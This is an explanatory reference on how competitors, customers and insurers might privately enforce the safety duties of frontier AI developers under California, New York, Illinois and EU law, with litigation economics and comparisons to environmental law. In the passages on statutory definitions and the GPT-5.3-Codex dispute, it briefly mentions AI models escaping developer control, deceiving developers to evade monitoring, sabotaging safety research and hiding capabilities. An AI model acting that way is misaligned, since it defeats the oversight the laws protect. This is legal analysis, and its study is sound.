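# Private enforcement of AI developers' safety obligations by competitors, customers and insurers

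## What safety duties do AI developers have, and who may enforce them?

Private enforcement is pressure from someone other than the state to obey a legal or contractual duty. It can be a lawsuit, a clause in a contract or a condition in an insurance policy. Public enforcement comes from government bodies such as regulators and state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states. US consumer and antitrust law have long used both.

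Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes that impose safety duties on companies, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. All four laws leave it to officials to punish breaches. Rivals, customers and insurers might be able to do some of the enforcement, but how much depends on what the duties are and how legislators worded the enforcement clauses.

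### Whom the state laws cover

The three state laws use mostly the same terms, because New York and Illinois borrowed them from California. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Large frontier developers have the heaviest duties.

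Legislators defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives one teenager deadly advice falls outside this definition, so the teenager's family would have to rely on other laws.

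### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the template for the rest. Its central duty is that a large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework states which risks the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels of danger. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company uses, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, its use of outside testers, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks from the company's internal use of its models.

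The legislature left each company to set its own thresholds, which then bind it. Justine Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

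The second duty is to publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must do so before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must include basic information (release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions on use). Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redactions as far as confidentiality and security permit.

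Then there is incident reporting. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four events count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
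- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

This list is narrow. If a model broke into another company's servers and did a few million dollars of damage, but injured no one and did not deceive its developer, the developer could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report.

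Finally, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own framework. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed her state's law in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed with the legislature on amendments to align the law with California's, and she signed them on 27 March 2026. The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)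 Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The framework, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements carry over almost word for word. The deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours from when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. The office can also write further rules. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts with the office and renew it every two years.

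Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and most provisions take effect in January 2027, while the requirements for the framework and an annual independent audit take effect in January 2028. Illinois is the first American state to require such an audit of AI developers. The Act also includes the 72-hour deadline.

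The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail and includes deadlines in days for incident reports. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Only the European Commission enforces these duties, and its power to impose fines began in August 2026.

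| Duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | May private parties sue on the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: framework, transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | No express right and no express bar |
| California, SB 53: no retaliation against safety staff who report dangers or violations | The employee, in court | Court orders and attorney's fees, besides remedies under other laws | Yes, the employee |
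| New York, RAISE Act: same duties as California, 72-hour reporting | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, by express clause |
| New York, RAISE Act: ownership and contact statement | Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid assessments | No, by express clause |
| Illinois, SB 315: same duties, 72-hour reporting, annual audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | No, by express clause |
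| EU AI Act: evaluate models, mitigate systemic risk, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No express right; firms that build on a model may complain to the Commission's AI Office |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A large frontier developer by definition has annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest of them. Frontier developers below that threshold must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but in all three states the main civil penalties apply only to large developers.

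### What the enforcement clauses say about private suits

The wording differs materially between the states. In California a civil penalty "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General". "Only" applies to suits for the penalty, and the California Legislature did not expressly rule out other kinds of suit by other people.

New York and Illinois expressly disclaim a private right of action, meaning a right for private persons to sue over a breach of the statute, while California has no comparable disclaimer. The New York State Senate text lets the attorney general sue for penalties and provides that nothing in the article shall be construed "to establish, authorize or create a private right of action". The Illinois General Assembly's text includes a similar disclaimer and gives the penalty action "exclusively" to the attorney general. Wilson Sonsini notes the same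 difference between these two states and California.

California's SB 53 does give one group its own right to sue, the "covered employees" whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask for an injunction and recover attorney's fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. The claim covers only retaliation, so an employee can't use it to make the company publish a missing report or follow its framework.

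All three states' statutes also provide that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". So the bars in New York and Illinois mean only that these Acts create no private claim, and people keep the claims they already had under other law.

### Three forms of private enforcement

The most direct form of private enforcement is a lawsuit to hold the developer liable for breaking the framework law. The American frontier statutes give no one except Californian whistleblowers an express basis for such a suit.

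A plaintiff can also sue under a different law that the same conduct breaks. Such suits against AI companies are already common, though mostly over harms to individual users. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a family's complaint that combines wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn with a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot's drug advice "ran contrary to OpenAI’s own safety metrics", which shows how a company's own standards can be used as evidence in a suit brought on other grounds.

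Finally, a contract can create a safety duty without a statute. If a hospital buys access to a model, its contract could require the developer to follow its own published safety framework and let the hospital cancel if it doesn't. An insurer could make the same promise a condition of cover. The hospital or insurer could enforce these terms even where the legislature has left enforcement of public duties to the attorney general. But normally only a party to the contract can enforce it, and only on the terms it negotiated.

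Of the other laws a plaintiff might use, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) deserves a closer look, since many of the leading developers have their headquarters in California. It forbids business practices on three separate grounds:

- "Unlawful" practices break some other law. The UCL borrows that breach and makes it the basis for a suit.
- "Unfair" practices need not break any other law. The judge has to decide whether the conduct was unfair, and California courts have used more than one test for this.
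- "Fraudulent" practices are those likely to deceive the public, which is a looser requirement than common-law fraud.

Public officials can sue on any of the three grounds without having lost anything. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general has sued the company, alleging "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices and a public nuisance. A private plaintiff, however, must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice. A company that paid for a service because it believed a false safety claim might qualify, but a resident who is merely alarmed by what a laboratory is doing would not. Private plaintiffs who win can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages for further harm.

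A private plaintiff might be able to sue over a breach of SB 53 under the UCL's "unlawful" ground. The text gives some support for this, since the word "only" applies to civil penalties, the legislature left out the disclaimer that New York and Illinois adopted, and the Act preserves existing remedies. A developer would answer that the legislature chose a single public enforcer and that a UCL suit would circumvent that choice. Even a plaintiff who won that argument would have to satisfy the lost-money rule, which few could probably do, because a late incident report seldom costs an identifiable person any money.

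New York's general consumer law lets private parties sue only over deceptive acts and leaves unfair or abusive acts to the attorney general, as the law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (2026) explains. A customer suing under this law would therefore need to identify a misleading statement, because reckless conduct alone would not be enough.

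### Clear rules, open-ended standards and observability

How useful each of these routes is depends partly on whether the duty is a clear rule or an open-ended standard. Deciding whether a developer has broken a clear rule takes a few facts and little judgement. The 30-day limit for publishing a changed framework is a clear rule, because comparing two dates shows whether the developer met it. An open-ended standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it, so two careful judges could look at the same laboratory and disagree about whether it had complied.

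Observability is how readily someone outside the company can learn that a duty has been broken. A missing transparency report is highly observable because anyone can look for it online. In September 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for "loss of control" dangers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group did not need a leak or a subpoena to make this allegation, but it remains only an allegation until a court or the attorney general takes it up.

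Safety duties differ both in how clear they are and in how easily outsiders can check compliance. California's 15-day reporting deadline is very clear, but it runs from the day the company discovers the incident, which outsiders have no way of knowing, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. A customer or competitor could not tell whether a report was on time, late or never filed. Under the ban on misleading statements, the statement may be on the company's website for everyone to read, but it could take a long trial to decide whether it was materially misleading and whether the company made it reasonably and in good faith.

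A developer's duty to follow its own framework can fall almost anywhere on either scale, because the developer writes the text. A promise to run a named test before every release and publish the score is clear and easy to check. If the developer instead promises "appropriate safeguards" during internal use, an outsider can see little and would struggle to prove a breach even with access to the company's files. A developer worried about being sued has a reason to prefer the second wording.

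## Why would clear rules make private enforcement cheaper and more predictable?

Working out what a safety duty requires in practice costs money. A legislature that writes a clear rule pays for most of this work in advance, through hearings, expert advice and drafting. Under an open-ended standard, lawyers, expert witnesses and a judge do the work after a dispute arises, and they do it for that one case. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner analysed this trade-off in 1974, and Louis Kaplow, a legal economist at Harvard, later developed a fuller theory of it.

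### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, and courts give a standard its content afterwards. A rule costs more to write but less to apply, so it is cheaper overall if people apply it often enough. For example, "drive at a reasonable speed" is easy to draft, but every driver would have to guess what it meant, and every contested ticket would require an argument about the weather and the state of the road. With a limit of 70 miles per hour, lawmakers decide the question once for millions of drivers.

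If a clear rule for AI developers cost $5 million more to write than an open-ended standard, but saved the two sides $2.4 million in legal costs in each lawsuit over it, the rule would pay for itself by the third lawsuit. A clear rule also saves money when nobody sues, because a developer's lawyers can advise the company without writing a long memo on what a judge might find reasonable.

But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a rule for them applies far less often than a speed limit. Some duties still come up often, such as publishing a transparency report with every new model. A rule about what to do after a model escapes its developer's control should rarely be needed, so the case for drafting it in detail is weaker, unless a single dispute over it would be very expensive.

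A duty can also be fixed in advance and still be hard to apply. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is fixed. A 300-page testing protocol written in advance is a rule in Kaplow's sense, but a hospital that bought access to an AI model would need to hire an expert to find out whether the developer had followed the protocol. Private enforcers gain most from duties that are both fixed in advance and simple to check.

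Courts can also make a standard clearer by deciding cases. American copyright law permits "fair use" of other people's work, and judges decide what is fair by weighing four broad factors. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, describe a case about Google's stored copies of web pages. The court ruled for Google partly because the company followed the standard industry practice of respecting robots.txt, a file that website owners use to opt out. They suggest that the law on training language models could become more rule-like in a similar way, by drawing on outside technical guidelines. But somebody has to pay for the early lawsuits without knowing how they will end.

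### Whether to sue and whether to settle

Economists use a simple model of litigation to show how the clarity of rules affects whether a plaintiff sues. In the model, p is the plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning, and J is the amount the court would award if the plaintiff won. If each side pays its own lawyers, as is usual in American courts, the plaintiff sues when pJ is greater than its legal costs.

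Most disputes that get as far as a lawsuit still don't reach trial, because both sides can save money by settling. The plaintiff will accept any offer that beats what it expects from a trial, which is its own p times J, minus its costs. The defendant will pay anything up to what it expects to lose at trial, which is its own estimate of p times J, plus its costs. If the defendant's maximum is at least as high as the plaintiff's minimum, they can make a deal. Rearranging the terms gives the condition for a trial:

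(plaintiff's p − defendant's p) × J > both sides' costs added together

The two sides go to trial when their disagreement about the likely result, measured in dollars, is bigger than the cost of the trial.

Suppose a customer claims that a developer broke a safety promise, with $10 million at stake. The figures below are invented to show how the model works. Under the open-ended standard, the developer promised "appropriate safeguards", while under the clear rule it promised to publish the result of a named test before release.

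| | Open-ended standard | Clear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate of its chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Developer's estimate of the plaintiff's chance | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Trial costs for each side | $1.5 million | $0.3 million |
| Least the plaintiff would accept | $4.5 million | $8.7 million |
| Most the developer would pay | $3.5 million | $8.8 million |
| Disagreement in dollars | $4 million | $0.5 million |
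| Both sides' trial costs | $3 million | $0.6 million |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

With the clear rule, both sides can see on the developer's website that the test result is missing, so they reach almost the same view of the case and have little to argue about in front of a judge. The developer's expected bill also rises from at most $3.5 million to as much as $8.8 million, which gives it a stronger reason to publish the result.

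Clear rules also protect a developer that did what it promised. Under the open-ended standard, a plaintiff might still have a one-in-five chance of persuading a jury that a careful company's safeguards were inadequate. That chance is worth $2 million, which is more than the $1.5 million it costs to sue. If the company had plainly met a clear rule, the plaintiff's chance might be one in fifty, worth $200,000. Suing under that rule would cost $300,000, so a plaintiff interested only in the money would not sue.

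Cheaper trials can still lead to more lawsuits. In the example, a plaintiff needs at least $2.5 million at stake to make suing worthwhile under the open-ended standard, but only about $333,000 under the clear rule. A small company that lost $1 million could therefore afford to enforce the rule but not the standard. This is a benefit for anyone who wants more private enforcement, though a developer may disagree.

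Lower trial costs alone also don't encourage settlement. If costs fell to $0.3 million a side while the estimates stayed at 0.6 and 0.2, the two sides would be even further from a deal, because they could take a $4 million disagreement to trial for a combined $0.6 million. In the example they settle, narrowly, because their estimates have moved closer together. If the developer put the plaintiff's chance at 0.83 instead of 0.85, the disagreement would be $0.7 million, more than the $0.6 million cost of a trial, and they would go to trial.

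A clear rule brings the two sides' estimates of the outcome closer only if both sides know the relevant facts. With California's 15-day reporting deadline, only the company knows when the 15 days began. The two sides might therefore disagree about whether it met the deadline as widely as they would about whether it took "reasonable care", at least until the court orders the company to hand over its records.

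### Breaches that cost nobody in particular anything

The analysis so far assumes that the plaintiff has $10 million at stake. But a breach such as a late incident report seldom costs any one person money, so J is usually close to zero for every private plaintiff. Even a plaintiff who was certain to win would then spend $300,000 on lawyers to recover almost nothing.

This complicates the argument for clear rules, because the clearest duties in the state laws are mostly deadlines and publication requirements of this kind. A person who has lost a great deal is more likely to base a claim on an open-ended duty such as reasonable care. So people tend to have no financial reason to enforce the duties that would be cheapest to enforce privately.

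Legislators can change this by raising J. They can set fixed damages, which the plaintiff receives for each violation without proving any loss, and they can make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal costs. Suppose a plaintiff has $100,000 at stake, a 90% chance of winning and legal costs of $300,000. If it can't recover its costs, it expects to win $90,000 and spend $300,000. If it can, it has a 90% chance of receiving $400,000, worth $360,000, and the suit becomes just worthwhile.

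Fee awards alone don't give a plaintiff with nothing at stake a financial reason to sue. A plaintiff who spends $300,000 on a case and has a 90% chance of getting it back expects to lose $30,000. An advocacy group might accept that loss because it cares about the issue, but a business generally wouldn't.

A court order can also be worth money. A rival developer might gain a lot from an order that delayed a competing model, even if the breach had hurt nobody. The rival's J would then be the commercial value of the delay, which may have very little to do with the danger to the public.

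### Letting the enforcer keep the fine

Giving the plaintiff the fine would also raise J. If California let anyone who proved a violation of SB 53 keep a $1 million penalty, a plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning would spend $300,000 for an expected recovery of $900,000.

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a general system of private enforcement in 1974. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) describes their proposal as one in which private individuals and firms would investigate violations, bring the cases (including criminal prosecutions) and keep the fines. An enforcer who lost a case would have to reimburse the defendant's legal costs.

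The reimbursement would discourage weak suits. The plaintiff with a one-in-five chance of winning $10 million under the open-ended standard would now pay $1.5 million for its own lawyers and have an 80% chance of paying another $1.5 million for the developer's. It would expect to lose $700,000, so it wouldn't sue. A plaintiff with a 60% chance of winning would still expect to gain $3.9 million.

Landes and Posner note that England relied for centuries on a system similar to this proposal, with bounties for catching offenders and fines that the Crown shared with whoever had enforced the law. England gradually abandoned the system in the nineteenth century. Landes and Posner find a good economic reason for this change in what they call the overenforcement theorem, which holds that enforcers who work for profit will enforce the law too much.

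Suppose that a violation does $1 million of harm and the state catches one offender in ten. The state has to set the fine at $10 million to make the expected penalty equal the harm. The high fine saves money because the state can deter people by punishing a few of them heavily without paying to catch the rest. But if private enforcers collect the fine, each conviction earns them $10 million. More of them will enter until the average cost of a conviction rises to $10 million, and they will catch more than one offender in ten. Society ends up spending more on enforcement than the harm justifies. If the state cuts the fine to reduce private enforcement, it loses the cheap deterrence that the high fine provided.

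The theorem compares profit-seeking enforcers with an ideal public agency that chooses the best possible fine and amount of effort. It also assumes that public and private enforcers are equally good at catching offenders. A real attorney general has a limited budget and thousands of other matters, so actual public enforcement could easily fall short of the ideal.

For frontier AI, too little enforcement seems the likelier problem at present. The theorem applies when fines are much larger than the harm, but the American statutes set fines of a few million dollars at most to prevent catastrophes that could cost over a billion. If legislators raised the fines a great deal and let private parties collect them, too much enforcement would become a real danger, and clear rules would make it worse. A transparency report that omits one of the model's supported languages breaks a clear rule, just as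 one that omits the risk assessment does. An attorney general can ignore the missing language, but a private enforcer who earns a fine for each violation has no reason to.

### The case against clear rules for frontier AI

The economic argument takes for granted that legislators know what the rule should be. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, doubt that they do. They agree that specific rules are usually easier to verify and cheaper to enforce. Even so, they recommend that governments begin mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to keep the risks from frontier models at an acceptable level. (Their "principles" are what this reference calls open-ended standards.)

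Legislators can't write a good rule about when a company may release a model unless they know which tests measure danger and which scores are too high. Schuett and colleagues argue that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that testing has no settled best practices. A rule written too early could make every developer follow the same useless procedure. It could also discourage companies from inventing better safeguards, since they would get no legal credit for them. By the time the legislature amended the rule, it might be out of date again.

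They also worry that companies will obey a rule's wording but ignore its purpose. Their example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed official emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. A developer could similarly train a model to score well on whatever test the rule named.

Schuett and colleagues cite American nuclear regulation as a precedent. Regulators first imposed detailed requirements on power plants to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. The requirements were burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. From the 1990s, the regulator moved towards broader principles. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry had, and AI regulators have much less.

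They recommend that in the early years of regulation, governments require developers to follow high-level principles, but write specific rules where they already can, such as on what information developers must report. Regulators and independent third parties should closely monitor how companies apply the principles. Governments should urgently build expertise so that the regime can become more rule-based as good practice emerges. They would favour rules sooner if adequate safety measures already existed and officials could describe them, if researchers outside the companies could devise safeguards as well as those inside, and if legal certainty were a key aim.

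This case for principles is persuasive if a regulator enforces them, but much weaker if a customer or competitor does. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have investigative powers, the discretion to correct bad practices and perhaps permanent desks in developers' offices. A private plaintiff deciding whether to sue has none of these. They also argue that regulators will find it easier to judge a company's safety practices than to prescribe them, but a jury hearing its first AI case has no experience judging them. Large developers may be able to tolerate some uncertainty about what one regulator wants, but it would be harder to plan for dozens of plaintiffs with different theories of "acceptable risk".

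So one could accept everything Schuett and colleagues say about frontier AI and still want private parties to enforce the clear duties, leaving the open-ended ones to a regulator. Their exception for reporting requirements also supports this division, though it again raises the problem of a J close to zero.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) considers another alternative to rules, the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer might try to show, for instance, that the chance of its model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. It would break that claim into smaller ones, perhaps that the model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and support each with test results. A reviewer would then decide whether the argument is sound.

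Safety cases spread through the energy and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics of the older approach thought companies had been following design rules without asking whether the whole system was safe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little hard evidence that safety cases work better, although most practitioners consider them effective.

A safety case is much less convenient than a rule for an outsider who wants to enforce a duty. Buhl and colleagues point out that rules are typically public, clear-cut and manageable in length. Safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, and the regulator must judge whether one is good enough. They don't think either approach is obviously harder to game, since companies can exploit loopholes in rules or get a weak safety case past a reviewer.

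They conclude that regulators should use safety cases to decide when releasing a frontier model poses an unacceptable risk. Specific rules could cover the better-understood dangers or require particular safeguards. Regulators could also learn from earlier safety cases what good practice looks like and turn it into precise rules for later models of similar capability. This approach is sensible, but it would always leave the newest and potentially most dangerous models without precise rules, so private enforcers who depended on clear rules would lag behind the frontier.

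Safety cases could still be somewhat useful in private lawsuits. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could look back at a safety case to assess whether a developer had been negligent. A plaintiff who obtained it could do the same, checking each of the developer's claims against what the developer knew at the time. That might save the plaintiff some of the cost of reconstructing the developer's reasoning from thousands of emails.

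### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 avoids part of this debate because each large developer writes its own framework, so the state doesn't need to know the right rule. But someone still has to decide what the framework means, and an argument over that began within weeks after the law took effect.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires models at that level to have safeguards meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments because it did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Nolan,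 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report it published with the model.

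Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release, instead of calling the criteria unclear. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

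The dispute involves two disagreements. The first is about whether high cybersecurity risk is enough to trigger the safeguards or whether the model must also be autonomous. One clearer sentence could have prevented this disagreement. The second is about whether GPT-5.3-Codex is autonomous in the relevant sense, which drafting alone can't resolve. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied instead on proxy tests it considers reasonable and on its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

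In the litigation model, this case goes to trial. The Midas Project might put the chance of proving a violation at 0.6 or higher and OpenAI at 0.2 or lower, and both would need experts on how to measure autonomy. The ambiguity also helps OpenAI under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, because a statement about a vaguer framework is easier to defend as reasonable and made in good faith.

Calvin's complaint that OpenAI had not updated its plan involves another clear duty, the 30-day limit for publishing a material change to the framework. The deadline applied if the explanation in the safety report changed what the framework meant, but not if it only restated it. So even a rule with a fixed number of days can depend on an open-ended question, here whether a clarification is a material change.

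On the Midas Project's reading, one could rewrite the commitment as a clear rule like this:

*Before the company releases any model that it has classified as High for cybersecurity, it will put in place every safeguard listed in Annex A, whatever the model's level of autonomy. On or before the day of release it will publish a signed statement confirming that it has done so.*

Anyone could check most of this in a few minutes, without an expert on autonomy. Altman had announced the classification himself, and a look at the website would show whether the company had published the signed statement. If the company published it without having installed the safeguards, a court would have a specific false claim to examine, and the company would find it hard to argue that it had misunderstood its own annex.

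The new wording has drawbacks, though. If OpenAI was right that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act independently for long, the company would have had to delay a useful product to install unnecessary safeguards. The list in the annex would also go out of date, and a company might keep installing old safeguards because the rule named them, even after its researchers had found better ones. More would also depend on whether a model is classified as "High". OpenAI classifies its own models, so it would have a reason to place a borderline model one level lower and avoid the safeguards altogether. An outsider would then still have to argue about the company's judgement, this time over how it classified the model.

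A drafter who preferred OpenAI's reading could write an equally clear rule, such as one requiring the safeguards only when a model rated High also completes at least half of those tasks in a named test that would take a skilled person more than eight hours. This would exempt models that can't work independently. But it would make one of OpenAI's substitute tests the legal definition of autonomy while the company is still trying to develop a better measure. A developer could also train its models to stay below the threshold.

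Under either version, a watchdog group that lost no money through the release could still recover nothing. OpenAI would also have little reason to adopt the stricter wording voluntarily, but a large customer could insist on it in a contract and could then sue if OpenAI broke the promise.

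## What happened where other laws relied on private enforcers?

American legislators have let private parties enforce some environmental and consumer laws for decades. The closest tests of the economic argument are private enforcement of water pollution permits, of California's rules on toxic chemical warnings, and of laws that let people claim fixed damages for unwanted calls or for fingerprint scans they never agreed to. Less comparable systems include the warning letters that German competitors send one another and the rewards for insiders who sue on the US government's behalf.

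### Suing polluters with their own data

Under the federal Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge pollutants into protected waters. Permits usually set limits. These can be numeric, such as a range of acidity, or narrative, which means they are described in words (PennFuture, *2025 Supreme Court Environmental Decisions Recap*). The permit holder must measure its own discharges and report the results to the regulator.

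These reports give a plaintiff most of the evidence it needs. Lewis, Longman & Walker's *How to Protect Yourself Against the "Environmental Ambulance Chaser"* (2020), a law firm's advice to likely defendants, warns that anyone with a permit number can get a company's monitoring results and spill reports online or through a public records request. If a permit allows 30 milligrams of solids per litre and the plant reported 45 in March, the plaintiff has a written admission. Liability is strict, so it doesn't matter how careful the plant's managers were. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists the ease of proving violations among the factors that favour these suits.

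Before suing, a group must send a notice to the polluter and to federal and state regulators, then wait 60 days. The notice has to identify the limit that was violated, and where and when. The delay gives the polluter time to comply and officials time to act. The group can't sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the same violation in court. It usually can't sue over violations that have completely stopped either, according to the law firm Frantz Ward's *Citizen Suits Surge Amid Regulatory Rollbacks*. A group that wins gets a court order and can recover its legal costs, but any penalty goes to the US Treasury.

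Private parties sent fewer than 100 notices of intent to sue a year under federal environmental laws between 1978 and 1983, mostly under the Clean Water Act. They sent about 550 a year between 1998 and 2003. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) studied 16 years of environmental citizen suits and found that only 18% were ordinary enforcement cases against private entities, while most of the litigation challenged major government policies. They found little support for the fear that private groups were exploiting these laws.

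The 18% figure comes from a count of lawsuits, so it doesn't show how often private companies pay to settle a threatened suit before it is filed. An article in the National Law Review describes how some plaintiffs in California search a public database for likely violators, send out template notices with 15 to 30 pages of allegations, and rely on the cost of a defence to produce a settlement. Many companies pay confidentially before anyone files a complaint.

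California's State Water Resources Control Board tracked 60 citizen-suit notices for its report *Citizen Suit Enforcement Under the Federal Clean Water Act* (2011). It concluded that private suits generally did not interfere with its own enforcement and mostly addressed violations that its staff lacked the resources to pursue. The sample is small, and in some cases groups went ahead even though officials had already started enforcement. Still, this looks more like private parties filling a gap than like the excessive enforcement that Landes and Posner predicted.

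Private enforcers fill gaps in public enforcement only where someone wants to sue. Gardner (2025) shows in *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, using a dataset of notices under the Clean Water Act, that enforcement depends on the presence of interest groups. If no environmental group watches a river, a plant there can publish its own violations for years without anyone suing.

### *San Francisco v. EPA*

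Some permit terms were much less clear than a numeric limit. San Francisco's permit for a wastewater treatment plant prohibited discharges that "cause or contribute to" violations of water quality standards, regardless of what the city had done to prevent them. The city challenged these terms and lost in the court of appeals.

In March 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by 5 votes to 4. It ruled that the Clean Water Act does not let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into (SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*). The agency must instead specify the steps that a permit holder has to follow (the law firm Jones Day's *U.S. Supreme Court Limits EPA Clean Water Act Permitting Authority*, 2025). The Court called the rejected terms "end-result" requirements, which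 "do not spell out what a permittee must do or refrain from doing" (quoted in Dickinson Wright's *Supreme Court Limits EPA's Power Over NPDES Water Permits*).

A city would have reason to object to a permit term that made it responsible for the condition of the bay. It could follow every specific instruction in its permit and still be in breach because the bay was dirty, even if other dischargers had caused part of the pollution. It could not know in advance what was enough. A plaintiff would also have a harder case, since it would need experts to trace the pollution back to one pipe. A numeric limit on what leaves the pipe avoids both problems.

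Under the decision, a permit can still impose duties that aren't numerical limits, such as installing a particular filter or inspecting sewers every month, and an outsider could check whether the city had done so. But the regulator has to work out which steps will keep the water clean, which is the burden of writing a rule that Kaplow described. A regulator that doesn't know enough about a city's sewers may require the wrong steps, and the bay could then stay dirty even if the city complies fully.

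The ruling interprets one statute, so it doesn't limit what legislators can require of AI developers. But the problem it addresses would also arise if developers had a duty to prevent their models from contributing to a catastrophe. That duty is an end-result requirement, and whether a developer meets it depends partly on what users do with the model. An outsider could prove a breach only after the catastrophe.

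### California's chemical warnings

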